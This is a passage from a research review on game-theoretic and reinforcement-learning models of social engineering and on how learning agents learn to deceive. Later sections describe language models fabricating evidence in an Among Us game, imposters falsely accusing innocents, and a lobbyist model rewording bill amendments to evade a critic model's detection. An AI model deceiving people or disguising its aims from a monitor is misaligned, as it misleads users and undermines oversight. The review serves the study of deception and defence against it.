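Another option is to change what the agent learns. In 2003, Shoham and colleagues called independent Q-learning "unmotivated" because it treats the value of an action as unaffected by the other players' actions and assumes that the agent will get the best value available in the next state. Minimax-Q corrects both faults. It learns a value for each pair of actions, then picks the random mix of actions that does best against the most damaging reply. In zero-sum games it converges to the correct values. Even so, *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (2025) describes independent Q-learning as widely deployed.

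### A hand-written rule, and some gaps

The only detection strategy that Yang and Yu work out in detail doesn't use learning. For any email sender, the defender looks for several messages to different people, probably in one organisation. If the messages are similar enough, the defender checks whether most of them ask for something sensitive, such as money. If they do, the defender concludes that this is probably a social engineering attack.

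The rule needs a view across many inboxes, so an employer or email provider could use it but a single recipient could not. It would catch bulk phishing, but it would also flag a charity's appeal or a landlord's rent reminders, and it would miss a fake recruiter who writes to one engineer at a time. The rule is a fixed policy in the game, and an attacker could defeat it by rewording each message. Yang and Yu want their framework to include such human-written policies alongside learned ones, so the rule might serve as a starting point for a defender that adjusts the thresholds from experience.

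The paper has larger gaps than this. Yang and Yu ran no experiment, so the paper doesn't show whether agents trained this way would learn anything useful. (A Q-learning model of phishing followed in 2023.) They define a set of observations and a function that generates them, but leave both out of the tuple. They count victims among the agents at one point but give actions and rewards only to attackers and defenders. The matrix game also has no honest senders, so a defender can never raise a false alarm. These gaps are hard to fill from the forerunner that Yang and Yu name, Banerjee and Peng's *Countering Deception in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), because its text is difficult to obtain.

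### Fitting the theory into the game

Yang and Yu say that designers can build the theory's factors into states and actions, but don't specify which factors belong in which. Two later works make this easier. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 250 games of Avalon, in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage a team. After every round, an investigator rates its suspicion of each other player on five levels, from minimal to extreme, and notes what it thinks that player believes. For players it strongly suspects, it also notes what they want it to believe. *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) restates parts of interpersonal deception theory in computing terms. Cognitive load becomes the number and complexity of the operations an agent must perform, and leakage rises with load and falls with the agent's communicative skill.

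The following table is a reconstruction, except for its last column, which lists what Yang and Yu themselves supply.

| Construct | Place in the game | Possible encoding | In Yang and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Defender's or target's belief; attacker sees signs of it | Probability of attack, or the five levels of Saad and colleagues | Listed as a feature to model |
| Familiarity | State | Length of contact, mutual friends, past requests | Friend networks and personal context |
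| Information management | Attacker's actions | How complete, direct and clear to make each message | Listed as features of messages |
| Leakage | Defender's observations | Noisy signs that become likelier with load, following Sarkadi | Arousal, negative affect and cognitive effort |
| Interactivity | Available actions and order of moves | Who may reply, how soon, and whether questions are possible | Interaction in general, with no encoding |
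| Harm and inconvenience | Rewards | Losses from theft, refused honest senders and time spent checking | Rewards of 1 and −1 |

Suspicion is awkward to model because the target feels it and the attacker tries to infer it. If a model stores it as one number in a state that every agent can see, the attacker knows exactly how suspicious the target is. A more realistic model would show the attacker only the target's questions and changes of tone.

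Interactivity changes the rules of the game rather than adding another feature to the state. A researcher could therefore train the same agents in a one-way email game and a live chat game, and test whether attackers do better in the chat, as interpersonal deception theory predicts. Simulated agents would also let the researcher fix how much each sender has to hide, which the 2001 experiment on students did not control.

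Interpersonal deception theory gives the least guidance on rewards. It describes what deceivers and targets do, but not how many honest callers a bank should be willing to turn away to stop one thief.

### Who plays, and what they want

In a two-player model, the target can only be part of the environment. The function f might assign a 30% probability that a target in a given state sends the money after a friendly request. This works as long as the target's habits don't change. If targets learn from the attacks and from the defender's warnings, that probability changes and the defender's policy becomes outdated. A third player with its own policy can represent a target who ignores a warning because the last ten were false. Adding this player makes the learning problem harder, since the defender has to predict both a hostile agent and one it is trying to help.

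*Phishing for Phools in the Internet of Things* (2017) models one sender facing an unknown number of receivers of three types, who differ in how well they detect deception. This is mathematically equivalent to a game against a single receiver whose type is random, so the extra receivers don't make the model more complicated. The simplification suits a bulk phisher, who sends everyone the same thing, better than a long investment scam, in which the attacker adapts to one person.

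Yang and Yu's game is zero-sum, as is the one in a later security paper, *Draining the Water Hole* (2019). The paper models an organisation defending against watering hole attacks, in which the attacker takes over a legitimate website and redirects its visitors to a malicious one. The organisation deceptively alters its own network traffic, using the strategy with the best worst case. A zero-sum game is convenient here because the defender only has to assume that the attacker wants the defender to lose.

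In a conversation with strangers, though, some of the defender's losses benefit nobody. If a bank refuses an honest customer, the customer is annoyed and the bank loses business, but the attacker gains nothing. The same is true of time spent on checks. In a zero-sum model, these losses must count as gains for the attacker, so the resulting defender also prepares for attackers who aim to waste its time. Garrido-Merchán calls the choice of reward structure the most consequential line in the specification of a learning environment.

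The guarantees for zero-sum games don't carry over to general-sum games. Shoham and colleagues point out that minimax-Q no longer has a clear rationale there. Methods that aim for an equilibrium may face several, with no way for the players to agree on one. Shoham and colleagues would rather ask which learning strategy does best against a specified class of opponents. That seems the right question for a defender, which can describe the attackers it has met but can't expect to settle on an equilibrium with them.

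### Senders whose type is hidden

Yang and Yu's tuple does not distinguish what is true from what an agent can see. If the state records who is an attacker and the defender sees the state, the defender has nothing to detect. Including the observations that Yang and Yu define but leave out of the tuple would solve this by making the game partially observable, meaning that an agent cannot see the whole state. The agent then acts on a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to what it can't see, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

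The standard illustration is the tiger game, the running example in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011). A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The player gains 10 by opening the prize door and loses 100 by opening the tiger's door. The player can instead give up 1 to listen for a growl, which comes from the correct side 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is worthwhile only if the player is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. A growl on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there from 50% to only 85%, so opening the door on the right becomes worthwhile only after a second growl on the left raises it to 97%.

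A defender who can question a sender faces a similar choice between acting now and accepting a penalty to gather more information. Unlike the tiger, a human or software attacker benefits from the defender's mistakes and can find out what the defender listens for and change it.

Signalling games add that second party. A sender knows its own type, such as honest or malicious, and chooses a message. The receiver updates its belief about the sender's type and acts. In the basic version, the choice of message doesn't directly affect either player's payoff, and nothing in the message itself reveals a lie. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, argue that real deception is often partly detectable. They add a detector that raises an alarm on some share of deceptive messages and a smaller share of honest ones. The detector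 could represent a phishing filter or leakage, the signs that liars give off. The receiver updates its belief twice, once on the message and once on the alarm. If one type of sender is overwhelmingly more common, the receiver does best to ignore the alarm.

Some of their results don't carry over to social engineering, because both types of sender in their game gain when the receiver guesses wrong. That fits their case study, in which a network's owner disguises decoy machines as real ones and real ones as decoys. But an honest caller from a bank wants the customer to guess right. A model of social engineering therefore needs honest senders who want to be recognized as honest and attackers who want to pass for them.

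Garrido-Merchán explains how much information messages that are free to send can convey when the sender and receiver have different interests. In a classic model by Crawford and Sobel, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and the receiver tries to guess it, but the sender wants the guess to be too high by some amount b. If b is 0.05, the sender can credibly distinguish at most three ranges of numbers. If b is 0.1, it can distinguish at most two, and if b is 0.25 or more, its messages carry no information. By the same logic, a target who knew that a message came from a thief would ignore it, so the thief's messages have an effect only because honest people send similar ones.

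A message can better distinguish honest senders from attackers if attackers lose more by sending it. For example, a genuine bank employee loses little if the customer hangs up and calls the bank's published number, but an impostor loses the victim.

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender announces in advance how its messages will depend on the truth and must follow that rule. In the standard example, which Garrido-Merchán works through, a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, and 30% of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor discloses everything, the judge convicts only that 30%. If the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones, a "guilty" report raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50%, and the judge convicts 60% of all defendants. Half of those convicted are innocent, even though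 the judge knows the rule and reasons perfectly.

A scammer can hardly announce such a rule, so Bayesian persuasion is a poor model of a single scam. It may suit a platform that sends many messages to the same kind of user. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender and receiver who interact for a long time learn each other's strategies, which has much the same effect as an announced commitment, and that multi-agent reinforcement learning can approximate the solution. They also replaced the usual numerical signals with text, using language models as sender and receiver in settings such as a professor's recommendation letter. The model also fits a defender such as an email provider, which has to decide how often to warn users when it isn't sure. Users who have seen many warnings will have some idea of how reliable they are.

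### Beliefs about beliefs

According to interpersonal deception theory, a deceiver watches for suspicion and adapts to it, so a model of the attacker must include its beliefs about the target's beliefs. An ordinary model of partial observability can't represent these because it treats other agents as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that treating them this way makes an agent plan worse. If another agent may be opening doors in the tiger game, two growls from the same side are weaker evidence of where the tiger is, since it may have moved between them. An agent that treats the other player as noise also can't learn from that player's behaviour.

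The interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) adds models of the other agent to the things an agent is uncertain about. Beliefs are built up in levels so that they don't nest forever. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on. In a scam, a level-0 target might judge a stranger by how similar messages have turned out before. A level-1 attacker predicts what that target will find reassuring and writes it. A level-2 defender expects attackers to write reassuring messages, so it gives reassurance less weight.

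The computation required grows quickly with the number of levels. If an agent considers M models at each level, solving the problem at level l requires solving on the order of Mˡ single-agent problems, each of which is already hard. With ten models per level, that means about 100 problems at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3.

An agent that reasons more deeply than its opponent also has an advantage that the opponent can't remove by reasoning harder within its own level. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, stress that an agent can't in general infer the intentions of one that reasons more deeply, because that would require a model of itself from outside the hierarchy. In practice, a defender may not need to reason very deeply. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), which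 trained agents to hide their roles, stopped at beliefs about beliefs because earlier research had found limited benefit beyond that. But that finding doesn't rule out an attacker who reasons one step further than a particular defender expects.

### When the players are in different games

Each of these models lets players be uncertain about a shared game, whereas hypergames let them disagree about which game they are in. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of perceived games, one for each player, containing the players, actions and preferences which that player thinks exist. In the survey's example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, but one doesn't know that scissors is allowed. That player would sensibly choose paper, which can't lose to rock, and would then lose to scissors. Hypergame theorists call such an outcome a strategic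 surprise.

In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see the game differently, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. The fake job interview in the Binance case looks like a second-level hypergame, because the engineer thought that an employer and a candidate were deciding on a job, while the attackers knew both the real situation and what the engineer believed.

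An engineer who hasn't thought of an attack should be modelled differently from one who gives it a low probability, because under Bayes' rule evidence can raise a probability of 1% to 50% but can never raise zero. A player who hasn't thought of an attack will therefore explain every odd detail in some other way. In the dispute over truth-default theory, Levine's account, on which people consider deception only after a trigger, fits a hypergame better, while the adaptive lie detector account fits a Bayesian model. A learning agent built as a hypergame player would need a separate rule for when to add an attacker to its model of the game, and the theory of triggers might supply one.

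Hypergames are harder to train with because they usually only rank outcomes, whereas reinforcement learning needs numerical values. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that practical applications often simplified the theory heavily. They also found no standard formal language for writing hypergames that software agents could use.

### A worked example: when to check a sender

Suppose that one sender in ten is an attacker, and that the defender can check a sender by asking a question. Attackers evade the question 60% of the time, and honest senders 10% of the time, perhaps because they are busy or find the question intrusive. The defender loses 100 points for complying with an attacker, 20 for refusing an honest sender and 2 for checking. The defender loses nothing otherwise.

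Without a check, the defender loses an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per sender by complying with everyone and 0.9 × 20 = 18 by refusing everyone, so it does better to comply.

Now let the defender check everyone. Among 100 senders, 6 of the 10 attackers evade the question, and so do 9 of the 90 honest senders. By Bayes' rule the probability that an evasive sender is an attacker is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

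The defender would now lose 40 on average by complying with an evasive sender and 0.6 × 20 = 12 by refusing, so it refuses. Fewer than 5% of senders who answer are attackers, so the defender complies with them. The expected loss per sender is 7.8, made up of 2 for the check, 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 for refusing honest people and 0.04 × 100 = 4 for attackers who answered well. The check reduces the expected loss by 2.2 per sender, even though most of the senders the defender refuses are honest.

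Attackers whose evasions get them refused have a reason to prepare better answers. Once they evade only as often as honest senders, an evasion leaves the defender's belief that the sender is an attacker at 10%, so the defender learns nothing from the check. After checking, the defender's best option is still to comply with everyone, for a loss of 10 + 2 = 12.

| Defender's policy | Loss if attackers evade 60% | Loss if attackers evade 10% |
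|---|---|---|
| Comply without checking | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse without checking | 18 | 18 |
| Check, then refuse evasive senders | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Check, then comply with everyone | 12 | 12 |

A defender that learned its policy from the first kind of attacker will keep refusing evasive senders for a while, losing 12.8 per sender. It may take some time to notice that attackers have changed. In 200 checks, it should see about 30 evasions if attackers evade 60% of the time and about 20 if they have learned to answer, but chance alone moves the count by about five either way. The defender also gets incomplete feedback, because it may never find out whether a sender it refused was honest.

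When the defender does notice, it should stop checking. But if good answers take effort or resources to prepare, the attackers will then stop preparing them, and checking becomes worthwhile again. This is a version of matching pennies that game theorists study as the inspection game, in which an inspector spends resources to check whether someone has broken a rule. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that neither side has a fixed best action, so at equilibrium both choose at random, and how often each side checks or breaks the rule depends on the other side's payoffs. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) finds that the same holds when inspectors sometimes miss a violation.

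Suppose that a successful attack earns the attacker 100 and that preparing an answer costs 10. Prepared attackers evade 10% of the time and unprepared ones 60%. If the defender checks a share q of senders and refuses the evasive ones, preparation raises the attacker's chance of success by 0.5q, which is worth 50q and equals the cost of preparing when q is 20%. Checking breaks even for the defender when attackers evade 38% of the time, which happens if 44% of them prepare. In equilibrium, the defender therefore checks 20% of senders and 44% of attackers prepare.

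The defender's loss in this equilibrium is 10, the same as without the check. But the attackers' average profit falls from 100 to 88, which could drive some of them away. A model with a fixed share of attackers can't capture this benefit, so a designer who wants to know whether a defence deters attackers has to let them quit in the model.

The defender can do better by committing to a rate of checking that attackers can observe. If it checks just under 20% of senders, preparation isn't worthwhile for attackers, and they still evade 60% of the time. The defender's loss is then about 0.2 × 7.8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.56. This improvement is small, but it requires random checks, because always checking and never checking are both worse. Garrido-Merchán notes that a player who commits first to a random policy never does worse than in equilibrium, if the other side can see the commitment. In *Recursive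 Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who commits in this way keeps the other side law-abiding as long as any inspections remain.

The base rate of attackers matters as much as their skill. If attackers evade 60% of the time, this check is worth making only when more than about 6.5% of senders are attackers. Below about 3.2%, even a sender who evades is too unlikely to be an attacker to justify a refusal. Pawlick and colleagues describe this case, in which the receiver ignores the evidence. The share of attackers in most people's inboxes is probably well below both figures, so a defender should save its questions for when attackers are more common, such as when a new contact first asks for money. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018) uses a model that allows for this kind of timing, in which a defender faces a user of unknown type over several stages,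 beginning with phishing.

In the example, the defending agent gets no reward for a check itself, and checking is worthwhile only if the answer can change what the agent does. By contrast, META-SEA, a training system described in *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), rewards the agent at every turn for verifying and cross-checking, penalises dangerous actions such as transferring funds according to their severity, and adds a final reward that depends on whether the attack succeeded. Frequent rewards make it easier for the agent to learn which of its moves helped, but rewarding every check also gives it a reason to keep checking after attackers have learned the answers.

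The check in the example loses its value because answers are easy to fake. If faking a convincing answer lowered the attacker's payoff by more than 50, it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the defender checked every sender, and the defender would keep the whole saving of 2.2. Calling back on a published number probably meets that condition, unlike asking about the sender's job.

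## How do learning agents come to deceive one another?

In the inspection example, attackers could prepare false answers because the model included that option. Most learning agents have no option labelled as deception. They try out actions and messages, and repeat the ones that bring more reward. Reward alone can still lead one agent to deceive another if the first has private information, their interests conflict, and the second acts on what it infers from the first's behaviour. The war game of Ward and colleagues meets all these conditions, so a weak signaller that learned by trial and error should come to pose as a strong one.

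Deception earns agents more reward under these conditions, but a learner may still fail to discover it. Researchers have therefore often added a reward for misleading others or, with language models, told the model to hide something. Such results show only what agents can do, though that may be enough for training a defender against a simulated attacker. Deception that emerges from an ordinary reward is better evidence of what agents might do when nobody wants them to deceive.

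The experiments also differ in how much of Ward and colleagues' definition they test. Many record only behaviour, such as who won. Some also measure the target's beliefs, but very few examine what the deceiver believes or intends.

### Lies that nobody rewarded

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) showed that false messages can emerge from self-interest alone. In one task, six agents had to visit every free cell of a map as quickly as possible, and an agent scored whenever it entered a cell that no agent had visited. Each agent saw only its surroundings, but it could send nearby agents a string of numbers that encoded its position, the obstacles around it and the cells it had covered.

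The team first learned to maximise its members' combined reward, which made the messages informative and gave the members a reason to rely on them. The researchers then replaced one member with a self-interested agent, which learned to maximise its own reward while everyone else's policy stayed fixed. Finally, they let the rest of the team learn again.

| Stage | Average reward of the self-interested agent | Average reward of the others |
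|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | – | 67.1 |
| Self-interested agent cannot send messages | 45.5 | 58.6 |
| Self-interested agent can send messages | 103.7 | 45.6 |
| The others learn again | 32.9 | 60.8 |

The self-interested agent earned 128% more reward when it could send messages. The increase was 229% in a version where only the right-hand side of the map counted, and 112% in a task where 16 agents had to reach their own goals without blocking each other.

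Blumenkamp and Prorok trained an interpreter, a program that uses a cooperative agent's message to reconstruct what that agent has seen. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced a false account of the cells that agent had covered. That alone might only mean that the agent had switched to its own code, but its messages also distorted the other agents' internal estimates of the team's coverage. The study therefore tested the targets' beliefs, at least in the sense of what their networks represented.

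The learning rule makes it fairly clear why the self-interested agent sent these messages, although the study did not test its intentions. The rule adjusted the messages according to how they changed the other agents' actions, and favoured changes that raised the self-interested agent's reward. This calculation ran through the other agents' networks, which gave the agent an advantage over a real scammer, who has no such access to the target and has to learn from replies.

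The lies also depended on competition. When Blumenkamp and Prorok divided the map so that the agents no longer competed for the same cells, the self-interested agent did no better with messages than without. The lies also worked only until the other agents were allowed to adapt, after which those agents recovered most of what they had lost. The fixed phishing classifiers that Yang and Yu criticised have the same weakness as the team before it adapted. Because the two sides took turns learning, the experiment does not show what would happen if they adapted to each other continuously.

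### A bonus for changing beliefs

In a more complicated game, self-interest was not enough to make agents deceive each other. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, a 2022 paper by Matthew Aitchison, Lyndon Benke and Penny Sweetser, introduced a game called Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue players know where a general is and try to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find the general and shoot them. One green player harvests trees and has no stake in what happens to the general. Only red can see which team the players around it belong to. Players can't talk, so blue and green have to judge the others by how they move and where they shoot.

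The researchers' method, Bayesian belief manipulation, gives a player a bonus for actions that make others less confident of its true role. It assumes that an observer knows how each role tends to behave and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When a player takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the observer's belief in the player's true role r by

ρ = π(a | r, h) / Σ π(a | z, h) P(z)

Here π(a | z, h) is the probability that a player with role z would take that action, P(z) is the observer's earlier belief that the player has role z, and the sum runs over all roles. The bonus, −log ρ, is negative when the action is more typical of the player's true role than of the alternatives (ρ > 1) and positive when it is less typical.

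Suppose blue believes that a player has a 20% chance of being red, a 20% chance of being green and a 60% chance of being blue. The player then fires a shot that a red player would fire half the time and a green or blue player 5% of the time. Then ρ = 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 3.6, so blue's belief that the player is red rises from 20% to 71%. If the player is red, the bonus is about −1.27. If the player instead walks up to a tree, which a green player would do 60% of the time and a red or blue player 10% of the time, then ρ = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. Blue's belief that the player is red falls to 10%, and a red player earns a bonus of about 0.69.

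The history h is the player's belief about what the observer thinks the player has seen. It matters because the same shot can look different to different observers. If blue doesn't know that a general is standing in the line of fire, red may be able to shoot without giving itself away.

Each agent had a second network that predicted what the others were predicting about it. During training, this network learned from the other agents' actual predictions. Red therefore had better feedback than the deceiver in interpersonal deception theory, who has to infer suspicion from questions and changes of tone.

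Aitchison and colleagues trained four groups of agents in which red received the bonus, scaled to roughly a quarter of its reward, and four in which it did not. By the end of training, blue players gave the other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it did not. A blue player using only its own role and the number of players on each team would score 0.659, so blue players facing a deceptive red did worse than if they had ignored everything they saw during the game. However, the 95% confidence intervals (±0.08 and ±0.07) overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

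The bonus did less to help red win. On a scale from −10 to 10, red's average score improved from −8.71 to −7.21. Since red scores −10 when blue rescues the general and at least 5 otherwise, it must still have lost at least four games in five. Blue took longer to learn to beat a deceptive red but did equally well in the end.

This experiment measured blue's beliefs, and red knew its own role. But the experiment did not check whether red would have behaved differently if blue had already been fooled, which is how Ward and colleagues would test for intention. The bonus also does not distinguish deception from concealment, because red earns it by making blue unsure, even if blue believes nothing false.

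Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, although it had private information, opponents and an audience that acted on what it saw. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either worth less to red than they had expected or too hard to learn. Green, however, became more and more deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had started to imitate green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so green had to look like something else to survive. If so, deceivers can give innocent bystanders a reason to hide who they are, which would make a defender's job harder.

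### Decoys and detours

In *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, Mareddy and Maity (2025) trained both a deceiver and its target. A robber crosses a small grid towards one of several exits, and only the robber knows which one. At every step, a police officer sends one unit of reinforcements to the exit that the robber seems to be heading for. The robber aims to meet as few units as possible at its true exit. A detour towards a decoy exit can draw units away, but each extra step gives the officer another unit to send.

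The robber and the officer both used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the Q-values. The robber's reward combined a large bonus for reaching the exit with penalties for recent reinforcements there, for hitting obstacles and for taking time. It therefore rewarded the effect of deception without including a term for the officer's beliefs. The officer's reward did not depend on the true exit. If the robber's last step brought it closer to only one exit, the officer earned points for sending the unit there and lost points for sending it elsewhere. If the step brought the robber closer to several exits, the reward favoured the one with the lowest sum of remaining distance and units already in place. The officer therefore learned to follow its designers' theory of where robbers go, rather than learning from experience which movements were misleading.

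The following table gives the percentage of units that the trained officer sent to decoys when it faced the trained robber and each of two robbers that followed fixed rules.

| Setting | Robber walks straight to the exit | Robber visits a decoy first | Trained robber |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decoy | 28.6 | 34.0 | 28.6 |
| One decoy, with obstacles | 32.0 | 36.0 | 28.6 |
| Three decoys | 57.1 | 66.0 | 44.4 |
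| Three decoys, with obstacles | 57.1 | 80.5 | 78.2 |
| Exits that change each game | 53.1 | 64.0 | 40.3 |
| Exits that change, with obstacles | 52.8 | 60.2 | 72.3 |

The trained robber misdirected more units than a robber that walked straight to its exit in only two of the six settings, both with obstacles, and misdirected fewer in three. A robber that followed the simple rule of visiting a decoy first beat the trained robber in five of the six.

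These percentages may understate how well the trained robber did, because it was also trying to be quick. A robber that draws 2 units to a decoy and arrives after 7 steps finds 5 units at the true exit. One that wanders for 14 steps and draws away half the units finds 7. Mareddy and Maity compare the robbers by percentages rather than by the number of units waiting at the true exit, so their results do not show whether the trained robber failed to learn deception or learned that it was rarely worth the time.

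The officer's training had clearer benefits. When the robber walked straight to the exit and there was one decoy, an officer that sent units at random wasted 46% of them on the decoy, compared with 28.6% for the trained officer and 24.5% for one following a strategy from game theory. The trained officer's waste rose to 46.6% when the researchers removed the shaped rewards from training, and to 53.6% when they trained on fixed layouts only. They also report that the fully trained system covered the true exit 78% of the time, which does not fit their own definitions. If 28.6% of the units went to the only decoy, 71.4% must have gone to the true exit.

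The study measured only behaviour. Even a robber that is not trying to deceive leads the officer to misdirect some units, because its first steps may lead towards several exits at once. Misdirected units are therefore a sign of the officer's uncertainty, and only sometimes of deception.

An earlier experiment showed that a team can learn to deceive an opponent if its training goes in the right order. In *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, Ghiya and Sycara (2020) had two or three agents guard the same number of landmarks, one of which was valuable. The adversary did not know which one, and headed for the landmark that had an agent closest to it. The researchers first rewarded the team only for keeping the adversary away from the valuable landmark, but the agents never settled on sensible behaviour. They then taught the team to cover all the landmarks before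 gradually adding the reward for deception. The agent responsible for the valuable landmark learned to stand a little way from it.

As the deception reward's weight rose from 10% to 40%, the adversary chose the valuable landmark less often (11.6 on the study's count, down from 19.8, with two agents), but the team also covered the landmarks closely for fewer steps per game (14.4, down from 38.5). This study, too, tested only behaviour. The adversary followed a fixed rule and had no beliefs to measure, so the team may have learned only to exploit that rule.

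### Rewards from an interested party

Another way to influence a learning agent is to change what it gets rewarded for. Some researchers have built systems in which agents can reward each other, mainly to help them cooperate when selfish behaviour would leave everyone worse off. Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, reviewed these systems and warned that they give agents a new means of manipulation. In one design, the total reward of agent j is

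Rⱼ = Eⱼ + Σ Gᵢⱼ

where Eⱼ comes from the environment and Gᵢⱼ is what another agent i chooses to give. The learning rule treats both parts alike, so whoever controls Gᵢⱼ has some control over what agent j learns to do.

Chelărescu illustrates the risk with Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. An agent with an unlimited supply of gifts could reward the other agents for not exploring, then keep most of the apples for itself.

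Whether this harms the others depends on what a gift is worth. If agents value gifts as much as apples, they are only selling their share. But they may lose out if their designer cares only about apples, or if the gifts stop. Suppose a Q-learner treats each day as a separate game and starts with a value of 0 for every action. Staying put yields 1 apple a day and exploring would yield 3, but another agent adds a gift worth 4 apples for staying. The learner soon values staying at close to 5 and has no reason to explore. When the gifts end, that value sinks towards 1, but the learner still values exploring at 0 because it has never tried it. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have to explore at random four times before it valued exploring above staying.

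The fake profits on a scam trading platform work in a similar way, and displaying them costs the scammer almost nothing. Where agents can reward each other, designers could subtract each gift from the giver's own reward. Chelărescu notes that the most successful gifting scheme in a study by Lupu and Precup did this. An attacker would then benefit only if it gained more from the target's mistake than it gave away to cause it.

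Chelărescu ran no experiment, and the evidence in the review is mostly indirect. The designers of one incentive system acknowledged that an agent might misuse it to exploit others. Another group noted that agents without a built-in form of guilt can exploit agents that have one. Neither observation shows whether an agent can learn to create false beliefs in others by rewarding them, or whether it would intend to.

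### Deception in conversation

Agents on a grid can mislead each other by where they walk, but interpersonal deception theory is mostly about what people say. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a set of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, the survivors each speak twice and then vote on whom to eject. Only the imposter knows everyone's role, so the crewmates have to judge from what they have seen.

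A reward for winning arrives long after the conversation and gives players little idea of which messages helped. The researchers therefore asked every living crewmate, before the discussion and after each message, whom it would vote for. They added up the probabilities that the crewmates gave to the real imposter. If a message raised this total from 0.8 to 1.2, the crewmate who sent it earned 0.4. Imposters earned the opposite, so they gained by making crewmates less sure who the imposter was. The researchers also trained crewmates separately to identify the imposter from what they saw and heard.

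Crewmates with the full training won about twice as often as those that learned only from the game's own rewards. They won between 51% and 56% of games against imposters trained specifically to beat them. The imposters learned to accuse an innocent crewmate in the style crewmates used, and crewmates who had not witnessed the murder sometimes believed them.

The designers had rewarded this deception, but untrained imposters also showed some of it when they faced strong crewmates. Sarkar and colleagues think these imposters were copying the messages that came before theirs. Language models also learn from much text in which people accuse, deny and mislead, so they have less to discover by trial and error than an agent on a grid does.

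More surprisingly, the crewmates lied too. Their reward did not favour false statements, yet they often made up evidence to persuade the others to eject the real imposter. An invented sighting of the imposter earned as much as a genuine one if the others believed it. The defending agents that Yang and Yu proposed could learn to do the same. If a defender were rewarded for making users suspicious of real attackers, it might invent reasons for suspicion. Users would avoid those attacks but have false ideas about how to recognise the next one.

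Sarkar and colleagues measured the listeners' beliefs throughout, but not whether speakers knew their claims were false or intended to mislead anyone. They also found that training can produce strategies that work only among familiar partners. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking and voted out the only player who still talked, the imposter. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

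### A lobbyist that learns from its critic

A year earlier, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*, had tested a subtler form of deception that needs no false statements. One language model played a lobbyist who had to write an amendment to a real US bill that would secretly benefit a particular company. Another played a critic and ranked 4 to 12 companies by how much they stood to gain from the amendment. If the critic put the right company first, it explained why, and the lobbyist planned a better disguise and tried again, for up to three drafts in total. In the paper's example, a lobbyist working for a heart-treatment company replaced a reference to cardiovascular disease with one to regenerative medicine, which would bring the company the same funding.

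The researchers call this process verbal reinforcement, but it differs from the reinforcement learning described so far because the model's weights do not change. Everything the model learns stays in the text of the conversation. The process resembles how a deceiver in interpersonal deception theory notices suspicion and repairs the story, although a human target would rarely explain exactly what revealed the deception.

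With the largest model in both roles, the critic identified the company in 83.7% of cases on the first draft and about 41% by the third. With the smallest version of the same model, the rate fell from 45% to about 31%. Some of the drop would have happened without any learning, because an amendment that escaped detection once counted as a success and the critic never tested it again. If the first-draft rates had applied to every new draft, the larger critic would have been right three times in a row in at least 59% of cases. The actual figure was about 41%, so the feedback probably helped. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives a minimum of 9%, so luck could explain the whole drop.

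By the automated scoring, the largest model's amendments still delivered 83.5% of the intended benefits on the third draft, down from 96.1% on the first, so the lobbyists didn't escape detection simply by giving up on their goal.

The deception in this experiment came from an instruction to conceal the benefit. In a smaller test with a mid-sized model, the critic identified the company 62.1% of the time when the lobbyist had this instruction and 78.1% when it did not. Dogra and colleagues measured the critic's belief through its ranking, but a critic that must rank every company may put the wrong one first without believing that it benefits most. They did not test the lobbyist's intentions separately from its instructions.

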